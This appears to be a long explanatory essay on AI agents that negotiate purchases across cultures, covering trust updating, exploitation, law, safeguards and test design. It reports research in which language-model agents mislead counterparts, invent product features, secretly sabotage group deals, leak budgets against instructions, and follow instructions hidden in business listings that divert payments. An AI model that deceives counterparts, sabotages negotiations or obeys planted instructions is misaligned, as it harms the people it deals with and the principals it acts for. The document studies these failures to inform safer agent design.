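Haim and colleagues judged PAL by whether it scored more than people did, but a principal cares more about the agent's own score. In Lebanon, PAL averaged 132.6 points and PURB had averaged 159, so a principal would have been better off with PURB, even though PAL beat its opponents there and PURB lost to its own. The two sides together averaged 339 points in PURB's Lebanese games and 227 in PAL's. On the Lebanese boards where each side needed the other, PAL reached the goal only 35% of the time.

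In the United States, however, PAL scored about 23 points more than PURB, although the two sides' total was lower there too. The agents faced different groups of students, so some of these differences may be due to the students rather than the agents.

### How much a country's average helps

Before building PAL, Haim, Gal and colleagues tested whether a program could predict people's choices better if it learned from one country at a time. In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, they report that models trained on each country separately predicted how fully people would keep an agreement with 97.5% accuracy in Lebanon and 85.7% in the United States. A single model trained on both countries was 87.3% accurate.

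The gap between these percentages amounts to only five of the 276 agreements in the two countries. The separate models predicted 246 correctly and the combined one 241. Lebanon was also easier to predict, because people there nearly always kept their word. Country made more difference to predictions of whether someone would accept an offer. Out of 469 offers, the separate models were right about 347 and the combined one about 309.

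A country's average can also change a lot with the circumstances. Students in the United States had a reliability of 0.65 with PURB and 0.60 with PAL, but only 0.29 in the data used to train PAL. In Lebanon, reliability was 0.92 with PURB but 0.67 in PAL's training data, which included the games against an unreliable version of PURB. If every Lebanese game counted equally, people's reliability against the unreliable version would have been only about 0.32. The students seem to have kept their word mainly when their partner did.

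Haim and colleagues link the high Lebanese figures to a concern for honor in the Middle East. But they did not measure honor, and Israelis, who live in the same region, were less reliable.

An agent also can't easily apply what it has learned in one country to another. Kraus reports that adapting a later agent, which her group built on data from Israel and Egypt, took a lot of time and effort. A program for a three-player version of Colored Trails needed less work. For each country, it used one estimate of how often human players would miss a goal within their reach. With that estimate and a more cautious approach to risk, it outscored people in the United States, Israel and China.

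### Updating the estimate after each order

Whatever its starting point, an agent should revise its estimate as it learns how a counterpart behaves. PAL used a weighted average:

new estimate = 0.7 × old estimate + 0.3 × latest reliability

If the retailer's agent starts with an estimate of 0.7 and the pottery delivers 0.2 of the promised benefit on each of its first two orders, the estimate falls to 0.55 after the first order (0.49 + 0.06) and to 0.445 after the second (0.385 + 0.06).

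The earlier prediction study used the opposite weights, 0.3 for the old estimate and 0.7 for the latest result. That rule would lower the estimate to 0.35 and then 0.245. The estimate would fall sooner if a pottery had begun to fail, but it would also fall too far after one late lorry.

With PAL's weights, the starting figure still makes up 49% of the estimate after two orders and 17% after five. A retailer that orders twice a year would therefore feel the effects of a bad start for a long time. The next table compares a country-level start of 0.9 with a neutral start of 0.5, for a pottery that always delivers 0.9 of what it promises and one that always delivers 0.2:

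| Pottery and starting estimate | Start | After 1 order | After 2 orders | After 3 orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivers 0.9, country-level start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Delivers 0.9, neutral start | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Delivers 0.2, country-level start | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Delivers 0.2, neutral start | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With the country-level start, the agent correctly rates the pottery that fits the average from the beginning. With a neutral start, it would still underrate this pottery after three orders and might turn down good offers from it. But with the country-level start, the agent is slow to detect the bad pottery and would still rate it above 0.5 after two failed orders. In a country with a low average, the agent would instead underrate honest sellers, who would have to deliver several times before it trusted them.

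No one has measured how reliably potteries in each country deliver, which makes the choice harder. The available figures come from students trading chips. The retailer's own records are probably a better guide. If its new suppliers have delivered an average of 85% of what they promised on a first order, the agent can start with a reliability estimate of 0.85 for every new supplier, whatever its country.

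The starting trust value may also affect deals less than it affects the trust estimate. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated 20 projects in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. In one set of runs, the agents updated their trust in each other with the same weights as PAL. Those that started with a trust of 0.9 were slower to single out the saboteur than those that started at 0.1, but they reached agreement about as often (53.5% of negotiations, compared with 51.5%).

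The main finding was that agents could fail to use information about whom to distrust. In the settings the researchers focused on, giving agents their trust scores without advice never significantly raised the share of agreements. When the instructions also explained how to use the scores, one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reached agreement up to 23 percentage points more often than it did without any scores, but another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, benefited much less. All the parties were simulated, and they voted on joint projects rather than delivering goods. Still, if the retailer gives its agent a reliability figure for a seller, such as 0.55, it should include instructions for using it, for example to multiply the gain from that seller's offer by the figure before comparing offers.

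### When the counterpart is also an agent

If the pottery sends an agent, the owner's record still indicates whether the bowls will arrive, because the owner's staff have to fire them. The record is a weaker guide to whether the agent will stick to what it has said during the negotiation.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) revived Colored Trails to test six language models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the main version, the players promised to pay for some of each other's later moves. On average, they did not keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Reliability therefore varied far more between these models than between the students of different countries, although the experiments aren't directly comparable.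 If the pottery changed the model behind its agent, the retailer would have to start a new record for that agent.

Enforcement helped only when the terms were exact. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract. This rose to 79% when software turned the agreed terms into a list of squares and made the payments automatically, but fell to 46% when another model enforced the agreement by reading the original conversation. Wyse and colleagues found that players with the second kind of contract relied on it too heavily and turned down further trades they still needed. The retailer's agent could make a similar mistake if it treated a signed order as settling everything and ignored a message from the pottery proposing a useful change.

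### Kraus and Gelfand's disagreement

The researchers behind PURB and PAL did not agree on how cooperative such an agent should be. Kraus (2018) describes the argument in a short note on the website of Michele Gelfand, the psychologist who worked on both agents with her. Kraus wanted the agent to maximise its expected utility, which here means its average score over everything that might happen. Gelfand thought the agent needed to be cooperative, because people break agreements that are unfair. Kraus replied that if this was so, the risk of a broken agreement should be part of the utility function. (The note gives only her side of the discussion.)

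Her reply can be tried out on the bowls. Suppose the pottery is less likely to deliver an 8-week order the lower the price. The chances in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that a failed delivery costs the retailer 2,400 euros because it has already promised the bowls to customers:

| Price per bowl | Retailer's gain if the bowls arrive | Chance that they arrive | Expected gain if failure costs nothing | Expected gain if failure costs €2,400 |
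| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €9.50 | €3,500 | 50% | €1,750 | €550 |
| €10.25 | €2,750 | 80% | €2,200 | €1,720 |
| €11.00 | €2,000 | 95% | €1,900 | €1,780 |

An agent that ignored the risk would push for 9.50 euros, which has the lowest expected gain in both cases. An agent that included the risk and followed Kraus's method would choose 10.25 euros if a failure costs nothing, and the even split at 11 euros if a failure is expensive. To this extent, Kraus's formula can account for Gelfand's concern.

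The formula is only as good as its estimates, however. An agent has to know how much an unfair price lowers the chance of delivery, and neither study measured this by varying the fairness of a deal while keeping everything else the same. An agent can also leave out consequences that matter to its principal. PAL looked two rounds ahead in a game that its opponent would play only once, so it could ignore whether that student would trade with it again, but a retailer that wants to buy from the same pottery next season has to consider this.

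The two agents' results don't settle the argument either. PAL, which followed Kraus's approach, earned more than the more cooperative PURB in the United States and less in Lebanon. Kraus herself later cited her discussions with Gelfand to justify a student's agent that tried to maximise both its own utility and the two sides' combined utility.

Kraus's reply works only if the other side responds to unfair treatment. In the Lebanese game, PAL expected the student to keep the agreement whether or not PAL did, so the risk of the student breaking it gave PAL no reason to send the chips it had promised.

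## Preventing either side from being exploited

The retailer could lose money by being considerate, much as the student who sent PAL its last chips lost by keeping a promise. Suppose the pottery's owner notices that the retailer's agent raises its offer by 20 cents a bowl whenever a letter mentions a hard winter. Five such letters would cost the retailer 1,000 euros, whether or not the winter was hard. A firm can also exploit how an agent behaves in a particular language. Simulated sellers conceded more in Korean than in English, so a buyer might switch to Korean just to get a lower price from a seller's agent.

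The retailer's agent could also take advantage of the owner. Once it learns that the owner never refuses outright, it could ask for free packing, then free delivery, then a spare box of bowls, and record each vague answer as a yes. An owner who thinks it rude to correct a customer might end up paying for all three.

### Where hard bargaining ends

A workable definition is that one side exploits the other if it gains at the other's expense by a method that would stop working if the other side knew about it. The retailer can keep its limit of 13 euros secret without exploiting the pottery, because the pottery knows that buyers hide their limits and does the same. Opening at 9.50 euros, waiting a week and walking away are also ordinary hard bargaining, because they can work on an owner who knows what the agent is doing. Recording vague answers as agreement is exploitation, because it works only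 if the owner doesn't know about it. Using a better model than the pottery's is not exploitation in itself.

Bluffing is exploitation when the listener takes words at face value, but not when both sides expect bluffs and discount them. PAL's broken promises were also exploitation, since the student would have kept the chips if they had known PAL would break its word. PURB, by contrast, could have announced in advance its rule of withholding chips from people who had withheld theirs.

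Lower offers to groups that accept less are harder to classify. In the earlier example, the owner who was offered 9.80 euros a bowl instead of 10.60 knows the price, the quantity and the date, but not how the agent chose the price. If the owner would refuse after learning how, the agent is exploiting them. An owner who badly needs the order might sell at 9.80 anyway, and then the definition of exploitation doesn't apply. But the agent is still treating two identical sellers differently because of their groups, so a rule against exploitation can't replace a rule about equal treatment.

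### Agents that mislead and agents that believe them

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested honesty and credulity in five models. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap, in 80 trials per condition. The two agents had six rounds to reach a deal, and in each round both named a price and sent a message. In some conditions, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's.

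A judge model, GPT-5.2, scored the informed agent's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helpfulness even against its own interest. It scored the other agent's credulity from 0 for ignoring what it was told to 4 for complete trust. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, mostly because they made misleading claims rather than told outright lies. One seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a "fair price". The uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, so they were somewhat too trusting.

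Surprisingly, misleading the other side didn't get agents a better deal. The buyer took 58 to 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both sides' limits, and the seller took 62 to 68% when only the buyer knew them. The uninformed agents made opening offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials, and the informed agents conceded more than they needed to.

Training for profit made the agents more dangerous. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depended only on its own gain. With one training method, a seller that knew an untrained buyer's limit raised the price by 47% of the surplus (1.88 euros a bowl on the 8-week order), and the average price ended up above that limit. The trained sellers' honesty scores fell by as much as 0.72 points, although nothing in the training rewarded lying. These scores depend partly on the judge, and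 only one person, a member of the research team, checked a sample of 20 trials. Still, a retailer choosing an agent should ask whether the vendor trained it only to save money.

Telling an agent to be honest may not be enough either. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models writing product listings in competition with other sellers invented features at rates of 63 to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work deceived at a rate above 84% by default. GPT-5 deceived more when explicitly permitted to, but this did not help it win.

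Agents also vary in how easily false claims sway them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about rivals, and others hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

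Every model in that market favoured the first proposal, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. If the retailer's agent wrote to several potteries, an owner who considers it proper to consult the workshop before quoting could lose the order to one who replied in seconds. The agent can avoid this by setting a deadline for quotations and waiting until then to compare them.

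### When courtesy becomes a concession

Appeals for sympathy were among the earliest tactics to work on language models. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) found that agents pretending to be desperate improved their payoffs by 20% against GPT-4. One buyer wrote that it was "in such a bind" and asked the seller to lower the price a bit. The models are old, but the difficulty remains, because a pottery business that really was in trouble might write the same words. An agent that ignored every mention of hardship would treat that business's owner badly. The agent would do better to acknowledge the hardship but not change the price until it has consulted the retailer it represents.

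An accommodating agent can lose money even to an honest opponent. In the Yale tournament, Bergemann and colleagues found that accommodating buyers kept only 17 to 30% of the surplus, whether the goods were cheap or expensive. On the 8-week bowls, that would be 680 to 1,200 euros of the 4,000-euro surplus. The researchers warn against "helpful and agreeable" defaults in competitive settings.

Even accurate knowledge of the other side can lead an agent to concede more. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty, in 100 trials per condition. When the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The sellers understood what the buyers wanted but tended to concede it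 without asking for anything in return. An agent that has learned a pottery owner's bargaining conventions might do the same.

People with larger budgets may lose more when an agent bargains for them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 real products, with five different budgets. Many buyer agents told the seller their budget early, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Sellers then aimed for that figure, sometimes above the list price, and buyers accepted. Larger budgets also made the agents settle sooner, and average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Some of the models dated from before 2025 and newer ones may reveal less, but the retailer's agent also has a spending limit well above the price it should pay.

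None of these experiments varied culture, either by giving the two sides contrasting bargaining conventions or by comparing counterparts from different countries. Sinha and colleagues varied the language, but only between simulated agents. So it is unknown whether agents that learn a counterpart's conventions tend to use them against the counterpart, or how often people do the same to agents.

### What the agent owes each side

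On one view, the agent owes its principal every lawful advantage. The pottery's owner can refuse, ask other buyers or send an agent too, and an agent that holds back is giving away its principal's money. This assumes that people can recognise a bad deal. Anthropic found that 11 of the 28 participants in Project Deal who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another preferred the results they got with the weaker one. An agent can also exploit a weakness in far more deals than a human buyer can. If it finds that sellers who write very politely rarely object to late payment, it can pay all of them late.

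A second view is that the agent also owes the counterpart honesty and equal treatment. Equal treatment is harder to define. It could mean offering every pottery the same price or the same share of the surplus, and these differ if one pottery has lower costs. The retailer doesn't know the lowest price each pottery would accept, so only offering the same price is practical. The agent would make the same offer for the same bowls, date and quantity unless the seller's conduct gives it a reason to change the offer. It can still write a long letter to one owner and a short one to another.

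In the example with two groups of sellers, offering everyone 40%, rather than offering 20% to the group that accepts less, would cost the retailer an average of 480 euros per attempt with that group. A buyer who holds the first view would see this as giving money away to strangers.

Others want the platform to set the rules, so that honest agents don't lose business to dishonest ones. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers, and only the sellers knew the quality of the goods. When buyers' ratings were the only check, sellers exploited the system. Sellers deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which they forfeited if a buyer proved the claim false. Suppose a pottery spends 6 euros on each bowl and sells it for 11 by passing it off as a better kind. It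 gains 5 euros per bowl, but would lose 1 euro if it forfeited a deposit of 6.

A deposit doesn't deter sellers if buyers are too polite to challenge them, and penalties based on complaints have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that applies only when the complaint rate passes a threshold, about 7.5% in their setting, so that mistaken complaints don't hurt honest sellers. Suppose a seller misleads 20% of its buyers, and 5% of the satisfied ones complain by mistake. If 60% of misled buyers complain, the complaint rate is 16% and the seller pays a penalty. If only 15% of them complain, because complaining is embarrassing where they live, the rate is 7% and the seller pays nothing, so the platform protects these buyers less than it protects those who complain readily. The complaint rates in this example are invented.

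A platform could also have one neutral model serve both sides. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) examines this arrangement. The model has to work out each side's interests from a short conversation, so both sides would have to trust it with information they now keep secret.

The second view seems best for the retailer, because it wants to buy from this pottery again and the two firms may deal by email, with no platform to protect either one. The retailer's agent can be honest and make equal offers while still opening low, keeping its limits secret and walking away.

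### What the law covers

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The rule applies if the retailer's agent writes to the pottery's owner, but doesn't clearly apply if it writes only to the pottery's agent.

The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The list doesn't include culture, but the preamble mentions ethnic and religious minorities as people whose situation may make them vulnerable, so the ban might protect a migrant trader whom an agent singled out. The ban would be hard to apply to a polite owner in a country where most people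 are equally polite. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques doesn't depend on belonging to a group, but it also requires significant harm, and losing 1,000 euros on one order may not qualify.

Discrimination law comes closer to covering culture. An EU directive of 2000 forbids discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in supplying goods and services to the public. The EU's Court of Justice has said that shared language and cultural and traditional origins help to mark an ethnic group, but that country of birth alone doesn't establish ethnic origin. The directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, but it covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. A shop's agent that charged more to customers who wrote in a certain style could therefore break the law without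 recording anyone's ethnicity. It is less clear whether the directive covers the retailer's offers to a pottery, because the retailer is buying goods, not supplying them.

In the United States, a civil rights law of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, and the Supreme Court has ruled that this includes discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. Claimants have to prove that the discrimination was intentional, which would be difficult if an agent had learned on its own which sellers accept less. The law probably doesn't cover discrimination based on a bargaining habit that isn't tied to ethnicity.

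*Private Again* (2026) argues that agents could make it much harder for sellers to discriminate, because a buyer's agent needn't reveal the postcode or browsing history that sellers use to set prices. Any discrimination that did occur would also be harder to prove. But an agent that bargains in sentences may reveal the buyer's background through its language and manners, and a seller that has to deliver the goods needs the buyer's address.

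### Safeguards and what they cost

The retailer can keep its limits in a separate program that chooses each offer, and give the language model only the offer to put into words. The model then can't reveal a limit of 13 euros, and changing the language of the letter can't change the price. But the pricing program doesn't read letters, so if the owner hints that the kilns are full, the language model has to report this in a form the program can use, or the two firms may miss the 8-week deal. The program also can't price a term that nobody anticipated, such as payment on the day of delivery.

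Another rule is to concede only in return for something, for example by raising the price only if the owner accepts a later date. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by making both agents name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. If the retailer gains 2,000 euros per deal without the rule, it would have to gain 2,175 per deal with it to make up for the lost deals. In the experiment, the sellers' average score per deal rose by only about 5%, and the buyers' fell. The retailer could apply the rule only to concessions beyond the 300 euros it has set aside for goodwill.

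To check for unequal treatment, the retailer can give its agent the same letters several times and change only the counterpart's name or language. In one such test, reported in *What's in a Name?* (2024), a model suggested an average of $571 less pay for a security guard with a name associated with Black people than for one with a name associated with white people. When the prompt included a figure for comparison, the gap shrank to $59. Putting the pottery's catalogue price in the agent's instructions might help in the same way.

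Such a test can miss other problems. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 25,000 pricing judgments from a model called Jev and found only small differences between ethnic groups and genders. But when they asked Jev to sentence a shoplifter, raising an irrelevant dice total from 2 to 12 lengthened the sentence by about half a month. Changing a name also leaves the style of the letters the same, so the retailer should vary the style too. The runs cost little, but somebody has to prepare and translate the letters.

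Disclosing that an agent is speaking may put the person it represents at a greater disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less than the players presented as human, mostly because they got worse terms, not because they were left out of deals. Saying that the AI acted for a person made little difference.

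An 18% loss would cut a gain of 2,000 euros on the bowls to 1,640 euros. The actual loss might differ, because the pottery's owner has no third player to turn to and may not react as Americans did. The retailer should still disclose that it is using an AI agent, because the law may require it and an owner who finds out later has a reason to distrust everything the agent wrote.

Finally, the agent should refer unusual concessions to the retailer, such as a price above the catalogue's or anything given in response to a story it can't check. It should also refer unusual concessions by the owner. If an owner who has been asking for 12 euros suddenly agrees to 8.50, this may be a typing error or a courtesy that the owner doesn't expect the agent to accept, and someone at the retailer can phone to ask. Referrals slow the negotiation, however. If each takes a day, an agent that reports every 10-cent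 rise between 10 and 11 euros adds ten days. A threshold of 50 cents would avoid most of that delay, but it has to apply to the running total. Otherwise, the owner could still raise the price by a euro a bowl without a referral, by gaining 20 cents with each of the five letters about the winter.

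## Testing an agent before it is used

An agent that loses 50 cents a bowl whenever a seller is indirect will still bring back a signed order each time, so the retailer may never notice the problem. Testers can find it by running the agent through many negotiations before it writes to a real pottery. They should start with simulated sellers, ask bilingual reviewers to read the letters, pay people to bargain with the agent, and finally let it handle a few real orders with a person approving every message. Each stage costs more per negotiation than the one before but can reveal mistakes the earlier ones miss.

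The company that sells the agent can pay for all of this testing, but a retailer that expects to gain 2,000 euros from one order can't. The retailer should ask to see the company's test results.

### What to vary

The test should independently vary the language of the mandate, the language of the conversation and the seller's bargaining conventions. Two languages and two kinds of seller give eight combinations. Testers who compare only a direct seller writing in English with an indirect one writing in Korean can't tell whether the language or the conventions caused a difference, so they also need an indirect seller who writes in English and a direct one who writes in Korean. Eom and Khandwekar changed the language of the mandate and the conversation together in their English and Korean experiment, and they recommend separating the two in future work.

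The two kinds of seller should have the same price limits and priorities. The indirect seller should refuse, hint and agree in the same way as the pottery's owner. If the agent does much worse with the indirect seller, the testers can change one of that seller's habits at a time to find the cause.

The scenarios should include the bowls case, but an agent that always proposed 8-week delivery would pass it without understanding the negotiation. In another scenario, fast delivery could cost the pottery only 50 cents a bowl, which would make 4 weeks the better date. In a third, the pottery's lowest price could be above the retailer's highest for both dates, so the agent should end the talks politely. Other scenarios could include a gift offered out of courtesy, a story of hardship that the agent can't check, and a quarrel over late bowls.

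People from the seller's culture should screen the scenarios. When such raters checked 100 of Liu and colleagues' AI-written scenarios, they found 96% plausible but only 90% free of stereotypes. The testers should also hide about a third of the scenarios from whoever writes the agent's instructions, so the writer can't tailor the instructions to those scenarios.

### What to measure

Qian and colleagues recommend measuring how agents bargain as well as what their deals are worth. For the bowls, six measures cover both:

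| Measure | How to work it out |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | Deals as a share of the runs in which a deal could benefit both sides |
| Each side's gain | The average per attempt, counting a failed negotiation as zero |
| Joint gain lost | The best possible joint gain minus the joint gain achieved |
| Misread messages | The share of ambiguous messages that the agent interprets differently from what the seller meant |
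| Disputed commitments | The share of negotiations after which the two sides disagree about what they settled |
| Counterpart's view | The seller's ratings of the result, the process and the other side |

To count misread messages, testers need to know what the seller meant. A simulated seller can store the intended meaning of each message, and a human seller can pick "refusing", "undecided" or "agreeing" from a private menu before sending it. To find disputed commitments, testers should ask each side to write down the price, the quantity, the date and whether the deal is binding, without seeing the other's answer.

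The agreement rate can be misleading on its own. Suppose the agent negotiates for the bowls 100 times with each kind of seller. All its 8-week deals are at 11 euros and all its 4-week deals are at 13 (the figures are invented):

| | Direct seller | Indirect seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals for 8 weeks | 80 | 30 |
| Deals for 4 weeks | 0 | 60 |
| Retailer's average gain per attempt | €1,600 | €1,200 |
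| Joint gain lost per attempt | €800 | €1,600 |

The agent closes more deals with the indirect seller but loses twice as much of the possible joint gain, probably because it misses the hints about the kilns.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose 60% of negotiations end in a deal under one condition, and the testers want to know whether another condition raises this to 75%. They usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two agreement rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives

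runs per condition = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225, or about 150 runs per condition.

This assumes that every run is independent, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for comparing language models, warns that treating repeats as independent makes results look more precise than they are. To correct for this, testers can multiply the number of runs by

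1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation

The correlation is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always end the same way. Eom and Khandwekar planned 18 runs of each sale in each language, and their counts of deals imply a correlation of about 0.1. The multiplier is then 1 + 17 × 0.1, or 2.7, so the 150 runs become 405. Fewer repeats per scenario would reduce the total but require more scenarios:

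| Runs per scenario | Total runs per condition | Scenarios needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 180 | 60 |
| 18 | 405 | 23 |

Runs cost little, but someone has to write, translate and screen each scenario, so 23 scenarios may well be the cheapest choice. At this correlation, repeating the bowls case any number of times would give no more information than 10 independent runs. The 60 or so runs per language in the retailer's own check are therefore enough to learn how the agent handles the bowls order, but not other orders.

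The true correlation may be higher. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI systems that edit computer code, the multiplier ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 with 13 runs per task. A small pilot would give the testers a better estimate for their own scenarios. Using the same scenarios in every condition can reduce the number of runs needed, because a hard scenario lowers both rates. But *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that people who apply this reduction to the output of common calculators can easily end up with half the runs they need.

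Eight conditions with 405 runs each would take 3,240 runs. If the testers want only the overall effect of each factor, about 810 runs in total are enough, because every run counts towards all three comparisons. They should also choose the most important comparisons in advance, because six measures and three factors give 18 comparisons, and on average about one would look significant by chance.

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two conditions are equal. If each had an agreement rate of 75% in 150 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still range from about −10 to +10 percentage points. The testers should decide how large a drop they could tolerate and check that the interval excludes any larger drop.

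### Human data from a dispute over a jersey

Testers can check whether simulated sellers behave like people by comparing them with records of human negotiations. One source is *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), which contains text-chat disputes from 4,061 participants in over 75 countries.

The participants played a buyer and a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, who wanted it for a sick nephew, says the seller sent the wrong one, while the seller says the order was correct and all sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over a refund, the two reviews and who should apologise.

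Many such experiments tell participants how much each issue is worth to them. In this experiment, participants divided 100 points among the issues themselves, so someone who cared most about their reputation could value a review more than money. They received $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how well the outcome matched their priorities. Testers could use this method with an agent's human counterparts, since assigning everyone the same priorities might remove a cultural difference they want to study. The testers could still calculate the joint gain from the points.

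Before the dispute, participants answered 18 questions about dignity, face and honor. Afterwards, they guessed the other side's priorities and answered eight questions about subjective value, meaning how they felt about the result, themselves, the process and the other person. One question was whether they had lost face. Hale and colleagues cite earlier research which found that these feelings are a better predictor than the objective result of whether people follow through on an agreement. Testers could use the same eight questions to measure the counterpart's view.

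About 18% of the disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% of negotiations in a similar collection where people were making a deal. Buyers generally started out angrier than sellers. In the disputes that failed, sellers answered with anger and buyers became angrier. In those that ended in agreement, sellers tended not to return the anger, and buyers calmed down. This doesn't prove that the sellers' restraint produced the agreements, but it suggests that testers can send the agent a furious letter about late bowls and check that its reply deals with the complaint without accusing anyone.

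In one study, GPT-4o scored the emotions in each message, and these scores accounted for almost half of the variation in how people felt about the process and the other person. But a predictive model built from American pairs explained 24% of the variation in feelings among other American pairs and only 5% among South African pairs. The researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-4o had misread the South Africans' emotions or whether emotions affected them differently. In either case, testers should ask people how they felt instead of inferring it from their messages.

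The data are thin for most countries. Half of the 1,656 human pairs were two Americans, and only one pair was two Germans. In 341 pairs, the two people came from different countries. Another 749 participants argued with GPT-4 because no partner was available, and the researchers implied that it was human. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Conflict Scenario* reports that the collection has since grown to over 7,000 participants, with a focus on the United States and mainland China.

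### How simulated sellers differ from people

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, compared 248 of the human disputes with 250 simulated ones from each of four language models. They gave the models a mix of personalities and priorities similar to that of the people, but the models expressed more anger, and the amount varied less between disputes. Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from 53% of its disputes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from almost none.

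Of the models compared, GPT-4.1 came closest to people in how it expressed anger, and Claude in how often it appealed to interests, rights or power. All the disputes were in English and the models date from 2025, so testers would have to repeat the comparison with the model they plan to use as a seller.

Simulated negotiators can also settle on unrealistic prices. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled in the middle of the bargaining range, at about $230,000, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drifted to the seller's minimum of $225,000 whether they played buyer or seller. A simulated seller like that would sell the 8-week bowls for 9 euros, and an agent tuned against it might then expect real potteries to accept that price.

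Simulated sellers may also give vaguer answers than human sellers. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models tend to hedge too much, even when giving positive feedback. A simulated seller might therefore write "we will consider it" when it is ready to agree, and an agent that learned from such sellers could mistake a real refusal phrased that way for interest.

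The most direct comparison of simulated and real counterparts comes from a customer service study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked a shop's AI agent to carry out tasks such as changing an order. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of real Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with real Americans was 39%. Changing only the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

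The simulated customers used polite expressions such as "please" in 39% of their messages, about twice as often as real customers. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the failed simulated conversations but only 24% of the failed human ones, where the customer more often caused the problem, for example through a misunderstanding. Testing an agent only with simulated sellers could therefore lead testers to work on the wrong problem. The simulations matched Indian participants less well than Americans of the same age who spoke standard English. However, nobody in the study bargained, and all the conversations were in English.

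Telling a model to act as someone from a particular country can also distort cultural differences. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four models answer value and personality surveys as people from up to six countries. The differences between countries were 184 to 501% of their size among real people when the prompt gave only the country, but 14 to 59% when it gave a detailed profile. The usual accuracy scores mostly favoured the detailed profiles, so they wouldn't have revealed the problem. The researchers had assigned the traits in those profiles without regard to country, which may explain some of the flattening. A model told only to be "a Korean pottery owner" may therefore exaggerate how Koreans bargain, while one given a long life story may bargain like everybody else.

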